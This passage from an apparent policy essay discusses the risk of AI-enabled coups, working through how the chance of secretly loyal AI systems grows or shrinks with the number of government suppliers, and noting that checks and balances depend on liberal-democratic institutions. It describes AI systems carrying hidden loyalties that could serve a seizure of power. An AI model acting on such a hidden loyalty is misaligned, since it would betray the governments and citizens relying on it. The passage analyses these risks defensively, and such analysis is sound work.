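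Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects look for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several groups, and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Having a few frontier companies makes this last measure possible, but it can also raise the risk of a coup. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in its systems. If a coup needs the systems of two out of three suppliers, the chance that enough of them are compromised is about 0.7 percent. If any one supplier's systems could carry out the coup alone, using three suppliers instead of one raises the chance from 5 to about 14 percent. A government would therefore have to divide its forces so that no single company's systems could control them.

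Courts, legislatures and a free press have to enforce such rules, and their ability to do so differs greatly between countries. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems, but say that these presuppose liberal-democratic institutions. The United States has such institutions to defend, whereas in China the Communist Party would first have to accept limits on its own power, and a rival's AI programme gives it a reason to refuse.
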